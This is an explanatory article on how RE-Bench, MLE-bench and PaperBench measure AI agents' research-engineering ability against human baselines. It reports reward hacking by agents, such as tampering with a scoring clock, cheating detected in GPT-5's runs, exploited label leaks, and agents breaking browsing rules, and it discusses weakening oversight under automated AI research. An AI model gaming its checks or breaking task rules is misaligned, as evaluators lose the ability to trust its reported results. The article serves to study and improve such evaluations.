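# Measuring whether AI can do AI research: RE-Bench, MLE-bench and PaperBench

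## Why AI research ability is tested, and how agents are compared with people

AI research automation means AI systems doing some or all of the work of building better AI in place of human researchers. Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure how much of that work an AI system can do by itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench in 2024. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released MLE-bench in the same year and PaperBench in 2025. All three compare AI systems' scores with people's, because a score on an unfamiliar task is hard to interpret on its own. A score of 40% might be typical of a beginner, or higher than any specialist has achieved.

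The benchmarks mostly cover research engineering, the part of machine-learning research that involves writing code, running experiments, debugging and improving results. Researchers also have to decide which ideas are worth trying, and existing tests cover that far less well.

### The concern

The worry behind the tests is a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements, the improvements yield more capable AI systems, and those systems find further improvements. If the loop ran strongly enough, progress would become much faster than human researchers could make it, an outcome known as an intelligence explosion. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain that this might happen because a company could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, around the clock, for as long as it had the computing power. They add that a shortage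 of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into a working organisation could slow the loop. They call the empirical evidence for the stronger scenarios limited, but think at least some speed-up is plausible.

Faster progress would bring both the benefits and the dangers of AI sooner, but efforts to manage the dangers may not speed up with it. Chan and colleagues argue that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure than capability, and that public institutions already need years to respond to a new technology. Oversight inside AI companies could also weaken. Automated researchers would produce more code and experiments for people to review, and staff who no longer do hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

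Owen and Bye (2026) note in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that leading companies say they are building automated AI researchers. Many people, including these companies, say that self-improving AI could be extremely dangerous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how much AI already speeds up research at one of these developers, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Outsiders can run benchmarks on public models without asking permission. Benchmarks can also give early warning, since a model may show a skill in a test before its developer relies on that skill for real research, and some developers tie safety measures to abilities of this kind. A rising score is a sign that automation is getting closer, but it may not show how far off automation still is.

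### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To do research engineering it has to act on a computer, so it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts it and decides when it stops. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works on a task by itself in a loop. The scaffold passes the task to the model, and the model replies with an action, such as a command that starts a training run. The scaffold executes the command and returns the output, and the model chooses its next action. This repeats until the model ends the run or time runs out. The basic setup in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a command line, a way to run Python code, a web browser and a reader for long documents.

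Changing the scaffold can change a score substantially. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in three scaffolds, and it earned medals in 8.7%, 4.4% and 0.8% of contests. The best scaffold, AIDE, is built for this kind of contest and kept prompting the model to improve its entry. In the other two, the model tended to quit early, sometimes within minutes. The effect is often smaller. When METR (2026) moved its own tasks to new evaluation software, two of the five models it compared did measurably better under the old setup, and the other three showed no clear difference. Still, any score reflects both the model and the scaffold, and a low one may be due to the scaffold.

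### Where the human scores come from

A human baseline is people's measured performance on the same or a similar task, which an evaluator uses to interpret an agent's score. Skilled people are expensive to hire, so the three benchmarks get their baselines in different ways.

RE-Bench makes the most direct comparison by giving experts the same task as the agent and a fixed number of hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who reused the RE-Bench data in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, report that participants had eight hours per task and were told to get the highest score they could. Participants also had access to AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Kwa and colleagues required an agent to match the average score of people who had worked between seven and nine hours.

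Here the task, scoring rule and nominal time limit are the same for agents and people. Background knowledge is harder to equalise. The participants were skilled outside contractors who were new to each task, and familiarity matters a lot in this work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real repair jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. So an agent that matches a contractor may be well behind a company's own researcher working in familiar code.

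The way people are paid also distorts the comparison. On HCAST, a broader set of METR tasks that drew on the same pool of people, participants earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. According to Kwa and colleagues, this encouraged them to guess quickly or give up, then move on to a task with better expected earnings. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. By the same measure, people whom METR paid for up to eight hours per task had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. RE-Bench participants had the same kind of incentives, but they presumably had less to gain from quitting because they had a fixed eight hours and a score to maximise.

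MLE-bench compares agents with people who have already competed on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests and publishes a ranking for each one. Chan and colleagues chose 75 past contests, had agents enter them, and looked up where each entry would have placed. This gives a very large human sample for almost no money, because no one has to be recruited. Prizes averaging about $26,000 a contest gave the best competitors a reason to keep trying.

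Because MLE-bench takes its human results from Kaggle rankings, it had little control over the conditions people worked under. Agents had 24 hours, while contestants often had weeks or months, and the rankings don't record how long anyone worked. Agents had a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory, while Kaggle offers a free one with 16 GB and contestants often use their own machines. The hardware probably mattered little for the agents of 2024, since GPT-4o did about as well with no graphics processor. Contestants could often submit up to five entries a day and see a score for each, but agents could check only that their file was valid.

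Agents have an advantage over the original contestants in MLE-bench because they can use newer methods, and their models may have read the winners' public write-ups. Chan and colleagues tested for the effect of prior knowledge by rewriting all 75 contest descriptions to make them hard to recognise, and GPT-4o's medal rate fell only from 8.5% to 8.4%. This suggests that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gained little from recognising the contests, but they don't guarantee the same for later models. An agent's rank is also an estimate of where it would have placed, because Kaggle often keeps the original test set private and the researchers had to build new ones from the public training data.

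PaperBench tasks are too long for an eight-hour sitting. The agent has to replicate the experiments of a recent machine-learning paper from scratch, which takes an expert at least several days. Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning, and collected three independent attempts at each of four of the benchmark's 20 papers. Participants worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours, including those when their machine ran experiments unattended. They had nearly the same instructions as the agents and could use AI assistants. Most attempts used the same processor as the agents, but four used a faster one.

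The hours are realistic, but the sample is tiny, and two choices favour the human participants. They worked on the papers they felt most confident about, while the agents attempted all of them. And after the first week, only the best of the three human attempts at each paper continued. Starace and colleagues did this to get an "expert" score, but it means they compared the best of three human attempts with the average of several runs by o1, an OpenAI model. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should justify summarising human results by anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model. They should also report how many people took part, how they recruited them, their qualifications and resources, and how the human test differed from the AI one.

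Human baselines are scarcer for longer tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Having people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks twice would take 3,200 hours of specialist work.

Some newer tests compare agents with finished human work instead of having people attempt the same tasks. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, gave agents up to 12 hours to improve a working starter solution to each of 100 scientific problems, and scored the results against established expert solutions. The two best agents beat the experts' solutions on 86% and 81% of problems, mostly by tailoring or combining known methods. Owen and Bye gave agents a harder target, a new training technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, and the agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's gains. This result comes from only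 one paper, but the gap suggests that beating an expert's solution means something quite different when the expert's method is already in the literature.

### Counting attempts

An agent can try the same task again and again, and its attempts will differ, because a model's output is partly random. A score therefore means little until one knows how many tries lie behind it. The usual measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent made n recorded attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, then

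pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Subtract it from 1 and what remains is the share with at least one success.

If an agent succeeds in two of eight attempts, its chance of success for k = 1 is 1 − 6/8, or 25%. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of those contain only failures, so the same agent's chance of at least one success is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

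The formula above is unbiased, whereas the simpler calculation 1 − 0.75⁴, which gives 68%, is too low on average over many experiments because it treats the observed 25% as the agent's true success rate. But the formula can still give a misleading estimate when k is close to n. With k = 7, every possible group of attempts must include a success because there are only six failures, so the estimate is 100%. Two successes in eight attempts are too little evidence to support that. Chan and colleagues, who average the formula over all contests, kept their main MLE-bench comparison to values of k no larger than half of n. The medal rate of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight.

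Best-of-k is the highest score from k separate attempts at a task, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts meets a set threshold. Best-of-k therefore suits tasks where results vary by degree, such as making a program run faster.

Whether best-of-k is fair depends on whether the agent itself can tell which attempt was best. On most RE-Bench tasks it can, because it has a scoring function to consult as it works. It can make eight attempts and submit the one with the best score, much as an engineer would when trying to speed up a program. That seems fair as long as the comparison counts the time for all the attempts, for example by comparing eight one-hour attempts with one person's eight hours.

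On PaperBench the agent never sees the grading rubric, and on MLE-bench it never sees its test score. A best-of-k score would therefore credit the agent with picking its best attempt when it had no way to know which one that was. Picking the best attempt is a skill in itself, and agents can do it badly. When Chan and colleagues let GPT-4o run for 100 hours, its medal count sometimes fell over time because AIDE's method of selecting its "best" entry was imperfect. Pass@k is likewise useful in practice only if someone can recognise a successful attempt. Even a visible score can mislead. Kaggle entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboard, so MLE-bench uses the private one, which contestants cannot see while they work.

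### The time budget

The time budget, the number of hours a person or an agent may spend on a task, can decide which does better, because agents start fast while people begin by reading. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

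The same thing happens on a larger scale with PaperBench. There, o1 mostly stopped improving after the first hour but was still ahead at three hours. The human scores rose slowly at the start, "perhaps as humans spend time digesting the paper", in the words of Starace and colleagues, but pulled ahead after 24 hours and were still higher at 48. They also note that RE-Bench had shown a similar pattern.

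How much time people need to overtake agents depends on the model and the task. When agents are compared with a finished expert solution, the solution cannot retake the lead, because it does not improve with more time as a person's work can. The two best agents in Xuan's test passed the expert solution within two hours on average. An hour of an agent's work is also a different resource from an hour of a person's. Starace and colleagues estimated the model fees for a 12-hour run of o1 on one paper at about $400, and anyone willing to pay can run several agents at once.

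One way around the problem is to compare how long each side takes to reach a given score. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses this method to measure uplift, the gain in speed or quality that people get from working with an AI system. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further). Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight.

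## METR's comparisons of AI agents with human experts

RE-Bench, which METR released in November 2024, consists of open-ended research engineering problems. The person or agent has to improve something measurable, such as the error of a model in training, and a program scores the result. No score counts as finishing the task, so there is a reason to keep working until time runs out. Kwa and colleagues describe seven tasks in the suite and use human results from six.

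A continuous score lets evaluators distinguish an agent that got nine-tenths of the way to the experts' average from one that never got its code to run. It also lets them compare agents and people after different amounts of time, which is how RE-Bench showed that people overtook agents with more time.

Those results are now out of date. Kwa and colleagues reported that the best models were still below human level on these tasks in early 2025. By late 2026, METR found that models usually matched or beat the people it tested on coding and optimisation.

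### From scores to a time horizon

RE-Bench's few eight-hour tasks are of little use for measuring weaker models, which fail all of them, so in March 2025 Kwa and colleagues combined RE-Bench with easier tasks. They took 97 tasks from HCAST, which take from a minute to about 30 hours, and wrote 66 one-step tasks that take seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password.

METR then assigned each task a length. For most HCAST tasks, this was the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded, an average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. RE-Bench participants had worked to an eight-hour deadline, so METR set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours.

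Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure. The RE-Bench pass mark, the average human score, was demanding, since roughly half of the people would presumably miss it too. It also turned an agent's partial progress into a zero. For each model, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so p = σ(0) = 1/2, which matches the definition of a time horizon.

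Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. These figures imply a β close to 1 with natural logarithms, so the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon h divided by the task length t. The odds are about four to one (80%) on a 15-minute task and one to four (20%) on a four-hour task.

A horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies from task to task near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always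 failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025 (95% confidence interval: 171 to 249 days). They were more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. If the trend continued, models would reach a one-month horizon (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

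Part of the improvement came from agents getting better at abandoning an approach that wasn't working. A version of GPT-4 failed 31 runs, 12 of them because it kept repeating an action that had already failed. For o1, this caused only 2 of 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon, although the tasks it failed were harder.

The tasks are tidier than most research. Kwa and colleagues checked HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as novelty, a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of them and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each extra feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Success rates rose over time about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which is some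 evidence that the trend isn't confined to tidy work.

Doubling the horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's revised estimates, horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most of the doublings in that rise were in the easier range below 30 minutes.

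### Exploiting the scoring code

Because a program scores the work, an agent can sometimes raise its score by manipulating the program instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose the task is to speed up a training script, and the scoring program times the result. An agent that tampers with the clock could record an impossibly good time without making the script any faster.

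The design of RE-Bench makes faked scores a particular risk. On most tasks the agent can check its score as it works, so it can immediately see whether a trick raises it. When scores are continuous, one fake result can also raise an average substantially. Best-of-k scoring increases the risk because the evaluator keeps the highest of several scores, which will be the fake one.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning during METR's tests detected many cases of cheating. When METR revised its time-horizon suite in January 2026, it dropped 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40. Some of these tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to reward-hack.

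An undetected hack makes a failed run count as a success in the time-horizon calculation. This distorts the result most on the longest tasks, because there are few of them and each strongly affects where the curve crosses 50%. METR therefore screens the runs before fitting the curve. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. Published horizons thus depend partly on people's judgments about what counts as cheating.

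### The shortage of human times

By early 2026 the best models were passing most of METR's tasks. METR had just enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, but its *Progress Report* (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks left that strong models could not do. The curve has to be fitted to failures as well as successes, so if a model passes nearly every task, METR cannot estimate precisely where the model's success rate would drop to half.

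The uncertainty in METR's estimates had become wide by February 2026, when it measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

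Longer tasks would help, but researchers would have to time people on them. The original study used over 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and many yielded no usable time. Kwa and colleagues started with about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks and kept 286 after removing failures and those with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Timing people twice on fifty 32-hour tasks would take more hours than the whole study and could cost over a million dollars.

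METR bases its estimates for the other long tasks on evidence such as how long testers took to check a task or how long people needed for similar ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much this uncertainty affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less robust. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%.

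ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for everyone else, which could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. With the January revision, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. In its uplift pilot, METR did not have to time unaided people.

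### The harder tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the original study. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

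If that pace held, a 27-hour horizon would grow to a month of work in under ten months. That would be about autumn 2027, around a year before the earliest date in the 2025 forecast. The extrapolation assumes that the new tasks measure the same thing as the old ones, which is doubtful.

The February figure for Opus 4.6 shows why. The 12-hour estimate came from an easier suite that models had nearly exhausted, and the true figure could have been close to 5. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months would mean one doubling every seven or eight months, far slower than the reported pace, while starting from 5.3 hours would mean one about every four months. The new result is also close to the 24 hours that Cotra predicted in January for the end of 2026, though by March Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

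The best models still fail some of the harder tasks, but measured human completion times remain scarce. Most of the times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If the estimates are all too high or all too low by a similar factor, the 27-hour figure is wrong but the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would make the doubling time wrong too.

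### Tasks that need judgment

A program can check the answers to all of these tasks, but research also involves decisions that can't be checked this way, such as which question to pursue or what to measure. METR's November update included some tasks that involve such decisions, and the models did much worse on them.

In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had been testing this sort of reasoning for some months. In September, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a set of rated conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model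 quickly.

Models are improving at evaluation design. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can come close to METR's standard, or just pass it, and still not be one that a METR researcher would use.

Mythos 5 had shown the same unevenness in June. It solved some software tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

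Training probably explains part of the gap. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training reinforces the ones that earn a reward. Newsroom America notes that this method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Scores on easily checked tasks therefore probably overstate a model's overall research ability. Even in software work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole than when it relied on automatic tests.

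OpenAI also reported in November that its models did less well on real tasks from employees than on METR's original suite. Faisal describes a comparison by Ramez Naam, an author and investor, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, to be about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 times higher for OpenAI and 33 times higher for Google.

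Some of that difference may come from whose working time is used to measure task length, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to repair its code. If the companies timed their own experienced staff, the same work would count as a much shorter task, and the models' horizons would be shorter too. Even a factor of 18 would not explain the whole difference, so real work is probably harder for the models.

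It will be hard to tell how fast the gap is closing, because METR has only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Adding more of these tasks would take scarce expert time that METR also needs for its human baselines, since skilled people have to assess the results.

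## MLE-bench and PaperBench: contest medals and replicated papers

OpenAI built MLE-bench, released in October 2024, from old Kaggle contests, and PaperBench, released in April 2025, from published papers. Agents now earn medals in most of the contests, but replicating papers has proved harder.

### How a Kaggle contest becomes a test

Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished Kaggle contests. They excluded those organised by users, reviewed the remaining 586 by hand, and kept 75 that resembled current machine-learning work and could still be graded. They estimated that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take longer.

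In a typical contest, entrants train a model on labelled examples and submit its predictions for a test set whose labels are secret. Where Chan and colleagues had to rebuild the test set, they usually held back 10% of the public training examples and checked that a sample entry scored about the same on both the old set and the new one. The agent submits a file of predictions, which it has to generate by training or running a separate model, because a language model might otherwise fill in labels it had memorised.

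A program scores the file, and its place on the old leaderboard decides the medal. The thresholds are Kaggle's own and depend on the number of teams. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least a bronze. With 1,000 or more, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. In a contest of 2,000 teams, roughly the first 14 win gold.

The main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal. A bronze in a small contest is a modest achievement, but very few people could match a high score across the whole benchmark. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. Contestants also pick contests that suit them, whereas an agent has to enter all 75.

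The best agent of 2024, o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, earned medals in 16.9% of contests with one attempt at each. Many of the failures were mundane. About one in six of o1-preview's attempts ended without a valid submission, although agents could check their files for validity as often as they liked. Agents also ran commands that used up the machine's memory or disk space, which ended the run, and they rarely considered how long their code would take.

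### Scores since 2024

By October 2025 the best scores were more than twice as high. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Baidu's FM Agent earned medals in 43.56% of contests, averaged over three runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. FM Agent keeps several groups of candidate programs, alters and combines the better ones, and occasionally moves programs between groups. In December a new version reached 59.56% on the leaderboard that Chan and colleagues keep. It used the same underlying model, so the 16-point gain must have come from the scaffold or its resources.

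The best 2026 result under roughly comparable conditions is 70.22%, in *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. The agent used a DeepSeek model and earned medals in 54, 53 and 51 contests in three 24-hour runs. Its scaffold addresses the kinds of failure common in 2024. It saves a copy of the agent's whole working directory whenever a result comes in, so the agent can return to an earlier state when an approach stalls. A separate controller decides which jobs get the graphics processor and stops those that look unlikely to produce anything in time. On the 22 easiest contests, the medal rate fell from 80.3% to 66.7% when the developers removed the mechanism for choosing where to resume, and to 69.7% when they removed the controller.

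Even this result isn't directly comparable with the 2024 scores, because ScienceFlow could use two graphics processors and the original agents had one. Its developers estimate that with only one, its medal rate would have been 63.56%. Agents also differ in their preparation. According to *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026), an agent called ML-Master 2.0 first practised on 407 other Kaggle contests. This makes the comparison with other agents less fair, though it may make the comparison with people fairer, since human contestants also learn from earlier contests.

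Some high scores also depend on mistakes in the benchmark. An agent called Disarray, which combined four models, reached 77.78% in February 2026, but its makers disclosed that it used leaked test labels. In one contest, entrants predict whether someone's online request for a free pizza succeeded, and a data field naming the giver reveals the answer. Chan and colleagues list four contests with such leaks. Those contests make up 5.3 percentage points of the total score, so they could not account for all of Disarray's lead over the best entry without a leak warning, which scored 61.33%. Agents may also exploit a leak without their developers noticing. Chan and colleagues have postponed repairs until the second version of the benchmark because fixing the contests now would invalidate existing scores.

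The highest figure, medals in 80.0% of contests, comes from a quite different procedure. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) report it for their agent Praxist in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, along with 73.3% for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent went through the contests once, on processors with 80 GB of memory and with up to eight experiments running at a time. For Praxist, the developers counted the highest-scoring official attempt at each contest that passed their integrity checks. This is closer to best-of-k than to an average over three runs, and Li and colleagues decline to compare their results with the public leaderboard.

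Their own two agents are also hard to compare. After a screen for serious cheating, five of Claude Code's contests had no accepted score and counted as no medal, which is enough to account for the whole five-medal gap between the agents. The developers also rejected Praxist's best line of work on nine contests, but there they substituted a clean attempt. The cost difference is much clearer. Praxist's model use cost about $3,054, compared with $38,370 for Claude Code.

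### Comparing agents with past contestants

The original contestants had more time than agents do, but agents have newer tools. One of the 75 contests, on recognising birds from recordings, dates from 2013, and an agent can now download pretrained models that no one had then.

The results suggest that newer methods matter a great deal. FM Agent beat the median contestant in 51.56% of contests and won a medal in 43.56%, so about five in six of its above-median entries earned medals. In a large contest, only about one in five human teams above the median wins a medal. Agents apparently either fail at an old contest or beat most of the field comfortably. Crowded leaderboards partly explain this. In three of the contests, the top and median scores are nearly identical, so a tiny improvement can earn a medal.

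The models' training data may also have included the winners' solutions, a problem known as contamination. GPT-4o's medal rate barely changed when Chan and colleagues disguised the contest descriptions, but the uncertainty on the difference is a little over two percentage points either way, so the check could have missed an advantage worth about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. They also left the contest data unchanged, and a model could recognise it. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model (the model before its final training as an assistant) continued the table from a well-known beginners' contest, row by row, from memory.

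In a second check, Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o scored higher on contests it was more familiar with. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they saw in training, so the researchers measured the probability that GPT-4o's base model assigned to each contest's page and its five most popular discussion posts. They found no relation between this familiarity and GPT-4o's scores. They also disqualified any entry whose code was more than 60% similar to one of the contest's top 50 public solutions, and found no medal-winning entry that broke the rule. This kind of comparison can't easily detect an entry that borrows a strategy without copying the code.

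None of this evidence covers the models behind the 2026 scores, and contamination now seems to vary widely between models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether public base models would write out benchmark questions that were not in their input. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, an older coding test, along with their solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. These figures don't measure how much Kaggle material the models have memorized.

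*AgentGA* (2026), which used another set of Kaggle contests, recommends reading such scores as what a system can do with whatever public knowledge its model has, rather than as evidence that it solves each problem from scratch. That seems right for MLE-bench too. Working engineers also look up earlier solutions, so the skill is useful, but the original contestants could not look up the winning solution while the contest was running.

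### Replicating a paper

In PaperBench, an agent has to replicate a machine-learning paper, with no old leaderboard to be ranked on and no single number to maximise. Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers that the organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code for the experiments itself. It may browse the web but not look at the authors' code or at other replications. In 10 of 646 runs the agent broke this rule, and those runs scored zero.

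The agent must also leave a script that runs everything. Afterward, the evaluators copy its work to a fresh machine and run the script there. This rerun separates results that the code produces from numbers that the agent typed in. The evaluators allowed 12 hours for it, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. Few leading papers have experiments that finish so quickly, so most submissions probably attempted only a small part of the work.

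Starace and colleagues grade each submission with a rubric, a tree that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts until each can be marked pass or fail. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, and one of each paper's authors helped write its rubric. Some criteria concern whether the code looks correct, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. Each part is weighted by importance, and a larger part's score is the weighted average of the scores of the parts inside it.

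Suppose a paper has two parts, a main experiment with weight 3 and a smaller check with weight 1. The agent meets half of the main experiment's equally weighted criteria and all of the check's. Its score is

(3 × 50% + 1 × 100%) / (3 + 1) = 62.5%

The agent could score 62.5% without reproducing the main result, if it met only the criteria for writing and running the code. The score therefore isn't the share of the paper's findings that held up. o1 scored 43.4% when Starace and colleagues graded only its code, without running it, and 24.4% on the full test with the same scaffold.

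Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so a language model does it. For each criterion, the AI judge gets the paper, the rubric and the submission's ten most relevant files, and decides whether the submission passes. To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded partial replications of five papers themselves and compared the decisions. They summarise the agreement as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall is the share of people's passes that the judge found. With precision P and recall R,

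F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is high only when both are high. The chosen judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a precision and a recall of 0.83 and therefore an F1 of 0.83, while random guessing scored 0.49. A judge built on o1 reached 0.84, but cost $830 per submission instead of $66.

The judge's grades differed from human grades on about one criterion in six. These errors can't be spread evenly. A judge that passed a sixth of all failed criteria would give a worthless submission about 17%, but o3-mini's attempts at the papers averaged 2.6%. The errors probably matter more for partly successful submissions, the kind Starace and colleagues used to test the judge.

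Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main experiment, with 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% and the other four models less than 10%. All except Claude often stopped early, saying that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and prompted the models to work step by step. That raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two depended on the scaffold.

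### The human baseline for PaperBench

People did better than o1 but fell far short of a full replication. On three of the four papers they tried, their best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. Starace and colleagues left the fourth paper out of this comparison because the attempt at it ended after 24 hours.

The comparison favours people because it uses the best of their three attempts but o1's average. Taking o1's best run on each paper would probably add only a few points, because its scores varied little from run to run. Averaging the human attempts could make a larger difference, but no one can calculate it, because only the best attempt at each paper continued to 48 hours. The result is good evidence that a capable person with two days of working time could beat o1 on these papers, but much weaker evidence about the typical researcher. The 15-point lead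 could also easily change with a different three papers.

The small number of papers also makes the agents' scores less certain. Starace and colleagues give Claude's 21.0% a standard error of 0.8 points, based on three runs per paper. That figure reflects how much the score varies between runs on the same papers, but not how much it would change with 20 other papers. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which lists both PaperBench and MLE-bench among the company's tests of whether GPT-5.2 could help to improve AI, warns that error margins calculated from repeated attempts can be too narrow when there are few problems.

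### Replication tests from 2026

PaperBench's papers are now more than two years old, and the authors' code for almost all of them is online. Blocking a website during the test doesn't remove what a model has already learnt from it. New papers would need new rubrics, and each original rubric took several weeks to write.

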